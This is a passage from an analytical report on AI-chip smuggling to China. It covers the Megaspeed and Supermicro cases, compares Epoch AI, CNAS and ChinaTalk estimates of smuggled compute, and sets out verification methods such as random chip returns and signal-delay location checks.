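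A tracker can record where a box went after the declared buyer took delivery, which a customs form does not. If it shows that a server sold to a Malaysian data centre is in Shenzhen, an investigator no longer has to infer the diversion from an empty warehouse. But officials have to suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it, so trackers are better for confirming diversions than for discovering them. A tracker in the packaging also stays behind if someone repacks the server, as allegedly happened with Company-1's servers. Reuters found that resellers knew about the trackers and that some had removed them.

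Nobody has published how many shipments carried trackers or how many of those were diverted. These figures would be of little use for estimating how often shipments in general are diverted, because officials chose suspicious shipments to track.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

The case against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, began with a comparison of records. The company started in 2023 and rents out Nvidia chips, including to the Chinese company Alibaba. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to calculate that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 GPUs, by November 2025, according to reposts by MEXC and Crypto News Navigator. That is about $34,000 per GPU, a plausible price for chips sold in complete servers. According to Epoch AI's summary, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held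 tens of thousands fewer GPUs than it had imported.

To get from that difference to a number of diverted chips, an analyst has to subtract everything that could lawfully be elsewhere:

unexplained chips = imported − installed − in storage − lawfully moved on

Some of the chips were in storage. Press reports summarised by Senator Cotton's office describe US officials finding restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Some may have been in Indonesia, since the import count covers both countries and the reported shortfall concerns only Malaysia. The two counts may also have used different units, since Nvidia has sometimes counted each Blackwell chip as two GPUs. An inventory by serial number, taken at every site and warehouse on a single day, would account for all these possibilities. Without one, the shortfall shows only that the records do not match, and the number of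 smuggled chips could be much smaller than the shortfall.

The same press reports describe other warning signs: near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, managers who mostly lived in China, and chips that arrived through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Yet Megaspeed accounted for nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in one year.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable rules, including US export controls. Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had found no evidence of diversion, that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, and that renting chips to customers like Alibaba was permitted. Until November 2026, US rules did not generally stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad, so Alibaba's use of chips in Malaysia would not show that any had left Malaysia.

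The official investigation of Megaspeed was slow. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department, according to the Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. There were still no public charges on 1 December 2026. A week later, prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on behalf of Megaspeed had conspired with other businessmen to divert Nvidia servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The Justice Department added the new allegations to its existing Supermicro case, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026).

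The indictment makes it considerably more likely that some of the missing chips reached China. Investigators have not yet established in court that any did, or how many, and they have not shown that Nvidia knew.

### What Nvidia and the government knew

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. On 1 December 2026 House lawmakers questioned him behind closed doors for 11 hours. In his prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying that by the end of the day Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted.

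Two days later, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). This was an important concession from the head of the company, but he spoke about smuggling in general and did not say how many chips were involved.

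The House committee's Republican majority said Huang could not recall, or did not know, how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped the sales. The sales figure would be very useful for checking the 136,000 figure from customs records. Nvidia should be able to reconstruct much of it, though server makers and distributors may hold some of the records. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025.

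Accounts differ on how the sales ended. Nvidia says it put Megaspeed on its own block list in June 2025. According to press reports summarized by Senator Cotton's office, Megaspeed stopped ordering that summer, when Malaysia and Singapore began to crack down on smuggling. Dated orders and emails would show which company acted first. If Nvidia did, its checks worked, though only after billions of dollars of sales. If Megaspeed did, it was reacting to enforcement, which would itself be a warning sign.

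Lawmakers also want to know whether the government kept its suspicions from Nvidia. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it received none about Megaspeed, which was added to the Entity List only in November 2026. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate committee, has asked the Commerce Department for a list of every such letter since January 2025. The government can have a good reason to stay silent, because a warning may reach the suspects and end the investigation, but shipments can continue in the meantime. In this case, the inquiry began in 2024 and Nvidia did not block Megaspeed until June 2025.

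US officials reportedly suspect a former Megaspeed executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Her personal relationship with Huang raised concern that information might have reached Megaspeed. Huang said he did not believe he had ever given her anything sensitive or confidential.

### Warning signs and how far to trust them

Several of the same signs recur in these cases, and each has an innocent explanation.

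| Sign | Cases | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Orders exceed the buyer's data-centre space or power | Supermicro, Megaspeed | Construction is running late |
| A little-known firm quickly becomes a major customer | Supermicro, Megaspeed | New cloud companies do grow this fast |
| Servers sit in boxes or warehouses | Supermicro, Megaspeed | The site is waiting for power or cooling |
| The named end user takes no part in the deal | Thailand | A purchasing agent is handling it |
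| A buyer who failed one check returns with a new end user | Thailand | The distributor has several customers |

Requiring two signs before raising an alarm greatly reduces false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 shipments, a single screening test gave 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. If a second, independent test has the same error rates and both must flag a shipment, 81 correct alarms and about 25 false ones remain, but nine more diversions are missed.

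Warning signs of diversion are not independent, because several can have the same harmless cause. A new cloud company whose building is six months late, for example, will have too little power, a sudden jump in orders and a warehouse full of boxes. Together, those three signs are weaker evidence of diversion than they seem. A different kind of sign, such as a false lease or an end user who never answers emails, would add much stronger evidence.

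A buyer's data center capacity is the best thing to check first, because the buyer cannot run thousands of servers without power. Before shipping, a supplier can ask for the lease and the electricity contract, then confirm them with the landlord and the power company. The Supermicro indictment shows why this confirmation is necessary, since the buyer's documents may be false.

### Who noticed first

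Company staff were in the best position to stop a shipment because they saw the order before the goods left, but they were also the easiest to overrule. In the Thai case, the server maker and Nvidia both had doubts, and the sale collapsed. At Supermicro, the compliance team had doubts about a far larger customer, and prosecutors say a co-founder helped get the shipments released. The checks would be stronger if compliance staff could report a disputed order directly to BIS, or if nobody responsible for sales could lift a hold on a shipment.

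Company checks also cover only the company's own customers. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware points out in its account of Megaspeed, so it often relies on another firm to identify the end user. Nvidia's refusal to service diverted systems may deter some buyers, but it applies only after the chips have been diverted.

The anonymous email in the Thai case gave BIS the private correspondence of people planning a deal, which no customs database contains. Informants are valuable for this reason, but agencies can't count on having them, and they may be rivals or former partners with a grudge. BIS could check the screenshots against the server maker's emails. The seized phone then provided the conversation that the suppliers had never seen. Neither source would have helped much in measuring smuggling as a whole, because people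 inform on the deals they happen to know about.

Journalists were the first to make the Megaspeed discrepancy public. *The New York Times* wrote about the company's ownership and purchases in October 2025, more than a year before prosecutors unsealed the executive's indictment, and Bloomberg later published its count of imports. A newspaper can report a discrepancy that would not yet support a charge. But publication also gives anyone with something to hide time to move chips or destroy records, which is one reason investigators may have preferred to work in secret.

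## Estimating the smuggling that was never discovered

An informant or a suspicious compliance officer exposes one deal at a time, and nobody knows how many deals go unnoticed. An analyst who wants a national total therefore has to use the known cases to estimate how much smuggling was missed. The most detailed attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), produced the median estimate cited earlier, 660,000 smuggled H100e through 2025.

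Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate sales channel outside China and then reach a buyer in China, so one estimate starts from diversions and the other from the Chinese resale market. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. The spread of these totals gives the range for each estimate.

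### From known cases to a total

By the end of 2025, public allegations covered about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI left out attempts that had clearly failed. For Hao Global, it counted only the 1,776 chips that, according to the plea deal, reached China, not the full order. Supermicro, with 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, with 111,000, make up 89% of the computing power.

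The simplest way to get from these allegations to a total is

total smuggled = alleged amount × share of it that is accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI's middle values are 80% for accuracy and 24.5% for detection:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 920,000 H100e

The detection rate has by far the weakest support of the three inputs. Epoch AI drew partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects the rate for chip smuggling to be higher than for some other illicit trades because detecting a scheme is easier than stopping a shipment. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can find years of earlier deals in the records.

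There are reasons to assume a lower detection rate. Tax authorities can audit anyone who files a return, whereas BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia when CNAS wrote about smuggling in June 2025. Cases also take time to surface. The Supermicro charges came more than two years after the alleged scheme began and weeks before Epoch AI published, so other schemes from 2025 may still come to light.

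The table shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. The last column starts from Epoch AI's median diversion estimate of 530,000 and changes only that rate.

| Share detected | Hand calculation (H100e) | Scaled from Epoch AI's median (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.3 million |
| 24.5% | 920,000 | 530,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 216,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 162,000 |

Epoch AI estimates in its main text that 10 to 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10 to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The central estimate of total smuggling is nearly the same either way, but the low estimate is a third higher with a maximum detection rate of 60% than with 80%.

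The simulation's median of 530,000 is well below 920,000 because Epoch AI also discounts individual cases. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers went to China, and that Megaspeed diverted anywhere from none to all of its 50,000 missing chips. At the midpoints of these ranges, Supermicro accounts for 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed for 55,000 and the remaining cases for 30,000, a total of 191,000. The same formula then gives about 620,000. A median of 530,000 corresponds to counting about 162,000 of the alleged 282,000, so the simulation's discounts are somewhat steeper than the midpoints imply.

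Dividing by the detection rate magnifies any mistake about a known case, since each H100e on the list adds about 3.3 H100e to the estimated total. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, the hand calculation gives about 440,000 H100e instead of 620,000.

### Counting from the sellers' side

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise, and reporters can find them. The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year.

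Both inputs for 2024 come from CNAS. *The Wall Street Journal* found about 70 distributors in July 2024 and made direct contact with 25 of them. CNAS researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist found a similar total when they searched Chinese online marketplaces. Some sellers have no real stock or trade under several names, and others never advertise, so the researchers used a range of 38 to 150, roughly half to double that total. For sales, they used 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

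The middle of each range, in the sense of being as many times above the bottom as it is below the top, is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips:

75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips a year

Some buyers arrange imports without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, which raises the figure to roughly 146,000.

The estimate has a long upper tail because it multiplies two uncertain numbers. The number of sellers could be half or double its middle value, and sales per seller could be about an eighth of the middle value or eight times it. If both are at the low end, the total before the adjustment for direct imports is 8,000 chips, about 110,000 below the middle estimate. If both are at the high end, the total is 1.8 million, nearly 1.7 million above it. Epoch AI also simulates a separate sales volume for each seller, and a few very large sellers raise the total further.

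The volume per seller is the most doubtful number here. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggested an average of only about 200 chips a year per seller, or 14,000 chips for 70 sellers. Grunewald and Fist made 200 the bottom of their range because the same reports described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Those deals are a reasonable argument for a higher average, but reporters are more likely to hear about big deals. The middle value of 1,600 is a judgement about how much to raise the average.

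For 2025, Epoch AI had less reporting on the number of sellers, so it widened the range to 20 to 200. It also raised the upper limit on sales to 40,000 chips a year for the H20 ban from April to July, when Chinese buyers were looking for substitutes. The *Financial Times* reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in that period, almost $400 million of it through one company, Gate of the Era.

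### Combining the two results

| Calculation | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to diversion because indictments give specific quantities. Despite this weighting, the combined median is closer to the resale figure. This happens because a few very high totals in both simulations raise the mean above the median, and averaging the draws moves the combined median towards the mean.

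Averaging also narrows the range, because a high draw from one simulation is often averaged with a middling draw from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the two calculations tend to go wrong for different reasons, but they partly rely on the same reporting, and five of the cases appear on both the diversion list and the resale list. An analyst who thought one method might be wrong could pick each draw from one simulation or the other instead of averaging. The bottom of the 90% range would then fall between 180,000 and 230,000, and the top between 1.6 and 2.3 million. This wider range probably represents what is known more fairly.

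Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its combined range implies a slightly more than 5% chance that the total is 300,000 or lower. The diversion simulation alone gives a higher chance. The alleged 282,000 is not a lower bound because the Megaspeed chips make up so much of it.

### Why three similar estimates are not three confirmations

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Its model included both dealers and a second route, in which real cloud companies in Southeast Asia order chips directly and forward 40 to 99% of them to China. CNAS gave only a 20% chance that smugglers used this second route on a large scale in 2024. Most of the computing power in the cases exposed since then went through one or two very large buyers, much of it in 2025, so the second route probably deserves more weight now.

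ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published after the Supermicro indictment, put the total for the two years at 452,000 H100e. The table gives medians in H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets. The CNAS figure in the table is lower than 140,000 because Epoch AI converted it to H100e, assuming that about a third of the chips were older A100s.

| Year | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
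| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

These medians are close compared with the width of the ranges, but the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 number from CNAS and treated every chip as an H100. Epoch AI used CNAS's seller counts and volumes for its resale calculation. All three rely on much the same newspaper investigations, and the two later estimates both use the Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* report. Epoch AI also thanks the researchers behind the other two estimates for their comments. If the *Journal* and CNAS both counted twice as many sellers as existed, the error would affect all three estimates. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is the most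 independent part of the evidence, because much of it comes from prosecutors.

ChinaTalk's published range is also probably too wide for the model behind it, because ChinaTalk added the two years' lower limits to get the overall lower limit and did the same with the upper limits. That would be correct only if an overestimate in one year always came with an overestimate in the other.

The estimates also change substantially in response to news. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median for that year was more than ten times that number. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to the Supermicro charges.

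Policy analysts now quote such totals without their ranges. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That figure is consistent with either Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e, though the two use different units.

### Nvidia's denials and other doubts

Jensen Huang's statement that there was no evidence of diversion dates from May 2025, a month in which prosecutors say Supermicro servers were on their way to China. A denial of this kind is worth little unless the company has looked hard, and smugglers had prepared for inspections. CNAS describes a broker who rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house 2,400 H100s temporarily, in case Nvidia's staff came to check. Huang has since told senators that he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025, according to McGuire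 (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

The Megaspeed chips are better evidence for the sceptics. In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia located about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia named to US officials said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. In December 2026 Huang testified that Nvidia was still investigating, after Megaspeed had blocked some inspections (AP, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Until Nvidia publishes a list by serial number, Epoch AI's range of zero to 50,000 remains sensible, and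 the new indictment is a reason not to put much weight on zero.

Other evidence suggests a higher total. Grunewald also relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange $7.5 billion of shipments that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. The report relies on two people who know her, and nobody has established how many of these chips were among Megaspeed's own purchases. The average price would be about $31,000 per chip, which suggests the H100 class or better. If the claim is true, this network alone moved more chips than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined.

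Adding 240,000 to that list and dividing by 0.245 again would be a mistake. Epoch AI's total already allows for large undiscovered schemes, and discovering one moves it from the hidden part of the total to the known part. An analyst who adds the 240,000 should therefore also raise the detection rate. The total should rise only to the extent that the discovery is larger than the model predicted, and its lower end should rise most.

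SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China is also on the high side. At about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, that would be a million H100s, and newer chips would give more H100e for the same power. This total is in the upper half of Epoch AI's range, though it may include chips that arrived in 2026. The gap Juniewicz found in the Malaysian trade figures covers only one route, so it is compatible with any of these totals.

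The highest estimates are harder to believe when compared with Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, about 6% of the 4.5 million that Nvidia sold that year. The upper limit of Epoch AI's estimate, 751,000, would be one chip in six, a large share for a company whose largest customers are American cloud firms.

### What would narrow the range

Serial numbers from chips inside China would help most, because investigators could use them to measure the detection rate directly. If an agency collected 1,000 serial numbers from smuggled chips in Chinese data centres and markets, and found that 250 had passed through schemes it already knew about, the detection rate would be 25%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points of sampling error. Total diversion would then be between roughly 460,000 and 590,000 H100e, based on Epoch AI's figures for the known cases.

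The real uncertainty would be larger, since no agency could collect a random sample. Chips that a dealer photographs for an advertisement are much easier to find than chips in a military laboratory. A sample from several kinds of owner would still be much better than a comparison with tax evasion.

Investigators would be able to determine the size of the known cases from sales records. McGuire argues that they need to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's records would not be enough, because Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia blocked it. CNAS has proposed that owners abroad notify BIS whenever more than 100 controlled items change location or owner within three months. Smugglers would not report honestly, but the requirement would make it easier to spot owners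 who could not account for their chips.

Resale prices could at least show whether smuggling is getting harder. CNAS found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests plentiful supply. Epoch AI allows for resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. The order for 2,400 H100s cost $50,000 per chip, near the top of that range. Tracking the resale price of one chip model each month would show whether arrests and new rules had made chips scarcer, although prices also rise when demand does.

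None of the three estimates extends beyond December 2025. The closest thing to a later estimate is Grunewald's November 2026 judgement that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, but it does not include a figure for smuggling alone.

Extrapolating from recent growth would be unreliable. Epoch AI's median estimate tripled between 2024 and 2025, and another tripling would mean 1.4 million H100e in 2026 alone. But the H20 ban accounted for part of the earlier growth, and prosecutors have since broken up several large operations. Buyers still have reason to use smugglers because legal chips have been slow to arrive, with only about 40,000 H200s in mainland China by Grunewald's count. They also get more computing power from each smuggled chip. If smugglers moved the same 280,000 chips in 2026 as in 2025 and all of them were B200s, at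 about 2.5 H100e each, the total would be 700,000 H100e, nearly 50% more than in 2025.

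## Checking that delivered chips stay where they were sent

BIS can learn which of its approved buyers no longer have their chips only if someone checks particular chips after delivery. A national smuggling estimate does not identify individual buyers. The checks have to continue, because a buyer who has the chips today can sell them next month.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares methods that a government could have working within about a year. It rates each method against state-backed buyers, firms that hide behind shell companies, and professional brokers. A "high" rating means that all three would find the method difficult to evade. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

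| Method | Who could run it | Access to the owner's site or systems | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | BIS, the exporter or an outside auditor | None | Low |
| Site inspections | BIS or an auditor | Full | High |
| Video inspections | BIS or an auditor | Limited | Medium |
| Short-notice return of random chips | BIS or an auditor | Limited | High |
| Location by signal delay | The chip designer, at BIS's request | None | High |

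The auditors would need accreditation from BIS, which does not yet have a scheme for it.

### Documents and site visits

In a document check, an auditor picks some exported chips at random and follows each one through its papers: the licence, export filing, invoice, air waybill, carrier's tracking record and warehouse receipt. The names, quantities and destinations should agree at every step. If they do, the shipment was authorised and somebody recorded its arrival. The check is cheap, and language models could do much of the reading.

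Smugglers can forge documents, and the paper trail usually ends at the first resale. Under US rules, Nvidia or a server maker is liable for what a reseller does later only if it knew of the plan or ignored obvious warning signs. Auditors can rarely see a foreign reseller's records without help from the reseller's government. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see document checks mainly as a way to confirm that American companies are not selling directly to banned customers.

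Before a site inspection, the owner sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. During the visit, the inspectors choose chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the inventory and photograph them. This shows what hardware was in the building that day, but not where it was earlier.

The main weakness of inspections is that they can be staged. Besides the replica servers, the Supermicro indictment describes a defendant who posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can guard against this by checking the identity of everyone they meet, looking for tampered labels and running the servers. Visits cost too much in staff and travel to be routine, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and cases where another check has raised a doubt.

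### Video inspections

Video lets an auditor inspect a data centre without travelling there. Fixed cameras can film the racks continuously, or a staff member can carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions, which suits data centres that cannot install cameras. Either way, the auditor can see much of what a visitor would see, including rack labels and serial numbers.

However, the auditor relies on video, and AI can now generate a convincing live video of a room that doesn't exist. The auditor can make this fraud harder with surprise requests, such as asking staff to open a particular server or hold up a code sent a moment earlier. The camera can also carry a cryptographic certificate, which shows that the video comes from that device. If every fixed camera is in view of another, anyone who tampers with one will appear on the other's recording.

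### Asking for a chip back

BIS could also ask the owner to send in chips for inspection. It would draw serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips by an established carrier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would compare the chips with the export records, look for dummies and swapped labels, and send the chips back.

If a genuine chip arrives on time, it was very probably in the country when the request went out. The shorter deadline gives better evidence, since a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only about four hours. But a smuggler would also have to find the chip among thousands, remove it and get it through customs before the deadline. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

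The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake. To limit the cost, Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### How many chips to check

If the selection is random, inspectors can judge a large fleet from a small number of chips. Suppose a share *p* of the fleet is missing. Each check then has a probability *p* of picking a missing chip, and for *n* checks

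probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, the probability that 59 randomly chosen chips are all present is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Inspectors who check 59 chips therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet, provided the sample is a small part of it. If a smaller share of the chips is missing, inspectors need many more checks to detect it with the same confidence.

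| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed could not find 50,000 of 136,000 chips. If Megaspeed had been asked to send in seven chips chosen at random, there would have been a 96% chance that at least one was among those 50,000. Megaspeed could then have sent in that chip if it was merely in a warehouse.

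Finding no missing chips in a small sample is weak evidence that none are missing. If 1% of a fleet is missing, checking 59 chips will find nothing wrong more than half the time. A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of the loss. If 3 of the 59 chips checked are missing, the true share is probably between 1% and 14%, or 1,000 to 14,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000.

The formula assumes that a missing chip always fails its check. If replicas fool inspectors half the time, inspectors need 119 checks instead of 59 to detect a 5% loss. If replicas fool them every time, no number of checks is enough. An inspector with a limited budget should therefore spend it on a few checks that are hard to fool rather than on reading thousands of labels.

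Return requests also interrupt the owner's work. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be slight, because data centres already swap out failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would have about 450 swaps a year, and 59 requests would add 13%. For a fleet of 10,000, the same 59 requests would more than double the usual 45 swaps. BIS could ease the burden by lending replacements from a reserve.

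### What a registry has to contain

To draw chips at random, BIS needs a list of them. A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, its owner and where it is supposed to be. Mobile phone networks already use something similar. They can check a phone's unique number against a list of stolen phones before letting it connect.

BIS's licences and export filings show how many chips a company has received in total, but not how many it still holds. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centres that BIS has approved in advance under its "validated end user" programme must keep them and report on them twice a year.

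Errors in the registry would cause false alarms. Suppose an honest owner replaced 0.45% of its chips over a year and nobody updated the registry. A sample of 59 registered chips would then have a 23% chance of including at least one that the owner could not present. After a few such alarms, inspectors might start to treat real diversions as clerical mistakes.

Resale is harder to track than repairs, because each new owner has to report the change. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. A complete registry would also have to cover sales between foreign companies, and some governments may not help. Even a partial registry could expose some fraud, for example when two owners report the same serial number and at least one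 of the labels must be false.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that is running can help to prove where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. The signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

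A reply after 1 millisecond therefore places the chip within 100 km of the landmark.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The reply could arrive in as little as 3 milliseconds. If it takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km of Singapore and cannot be in China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 26 milliseconds. Some radio and satellite links carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use that speed instead. The minimum for Shenzhen would then be about 17 milliseconds, still well above 5.

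The landmark must also verify which chip replied. Recent AI chips each contain a unique secret cryptographic key. The landmark sends a new random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the landmark checks the signature against the matching public key. A recorded reply would fail this check because the number changes each time, and a reply from another chip would fail because it was signed with a different key. Signing time counts as travel time, so a chip that took 5 milliseconds to sign would add 500 km to the maximum distance. Designers therefore need the reply to be quick or its processing time to be predictable.

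Satellite positioning is more precise than delay methods but less suitable. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* points out that GPS signals may not reach chips inside a data centre and that even an unsophisticated adversary can fake them. It puts the precision of delay methods at about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method, which is often enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China but not which building it is in.

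### Slow replies, stolen keys and cost

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS found that signals between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than signals between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. In its trials with real landmarks, the strictest calculation, which uses a signal speed of 300 km per millisecond, often could not confirm that a nearby device was near. IAPS thinks this might happen in more than half of cases.

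More landmarks near the chips would reduce such failures, but some borders will still be difficult. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the reply came within 1 millisecond.

An owner who deliberately delays a reply makes the chip look farther away, which can turn a pass into an unclear result but cannot make a distant chip look close. IAPS therefore recommends a fixed time limit. If a chip misses it, the regulator treats the chip as possibly being in a banned country and looks for other evidence. Private links faster than the ordinary internet can make a chip look closer than it is if the regulator converts delay into distance using typical internet speeds, but not if the regulator uses the speed of light.

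A stolen key is more serious. Scher and Thiergart warn that if someone extracts a chip's secret key, another machine near the landmark can answer in the chip's place. An intruder who takes over a landmark could also report false times. The system therefore depends on the security of the chips and landmarks, and IAPS accepts that a determined and sophisticated adversary could probably get around it. By Avellar and Grunewald's own definitions, that would merit a rating of "medium" rather than "high".

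The equipment is cheap. IAPS estimated that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at up to $1 million for the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even $12.5 million would be less than $3 for each of the 4.5 million chips Nvidia sold in 2025.

Investigating the alarms would probably cost more. If 1% of those 4.5 million chips failed a check because of ordinary network trouble, BIS would have 45,000 failures to investigate. Grouping the results by data centre would help, since a faulty connection affects every chip at a site at once. CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and says that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

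CSET still prefers signal delay, with site inspections to follow up leads, and ranks return requests and video lower. Avellar and Grunewald give return requests their top rating. Bringing a chip to embassy staff gives stronger evidence about that chip, but a landmark can check the signal delay of every chip every day. The two methods therefore work well together, with signal delay used for all running chips and return requests for a random few and for any that stop responding.

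### Nothing to see before installation

A boxed chip has no power or network connection, so it cannot respond to a landmark's signal. Signal delay therefore cannot show where a chip is between the factory and the data centre, which is when smugglers often move chips, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did.

BIS could set a deadline for each chip's first reply, perhaps 90 days after delivery, so that a missing reply would be informative. If 2,000 chips had not replied by then, BIS could ask the owner for proof that they were in storage, request the return of a random sample, or send an inspector. Many of the missing replies would have an innocent explanation. But a random return request works just as well for boxed chips as for installed ones, so an honest owner could quickly prove that it still had them.

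Once a smuggled chip is in China, it can stay disconnected from every landmark. The method would then show which chip was missing and who was last responsible for it, but not where it had gone.

### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has built a version of this system, which it announced in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the health of large groups of GPUs. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the company had privately demonstrated a feature that could indicate which country a chip was in, using the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers.

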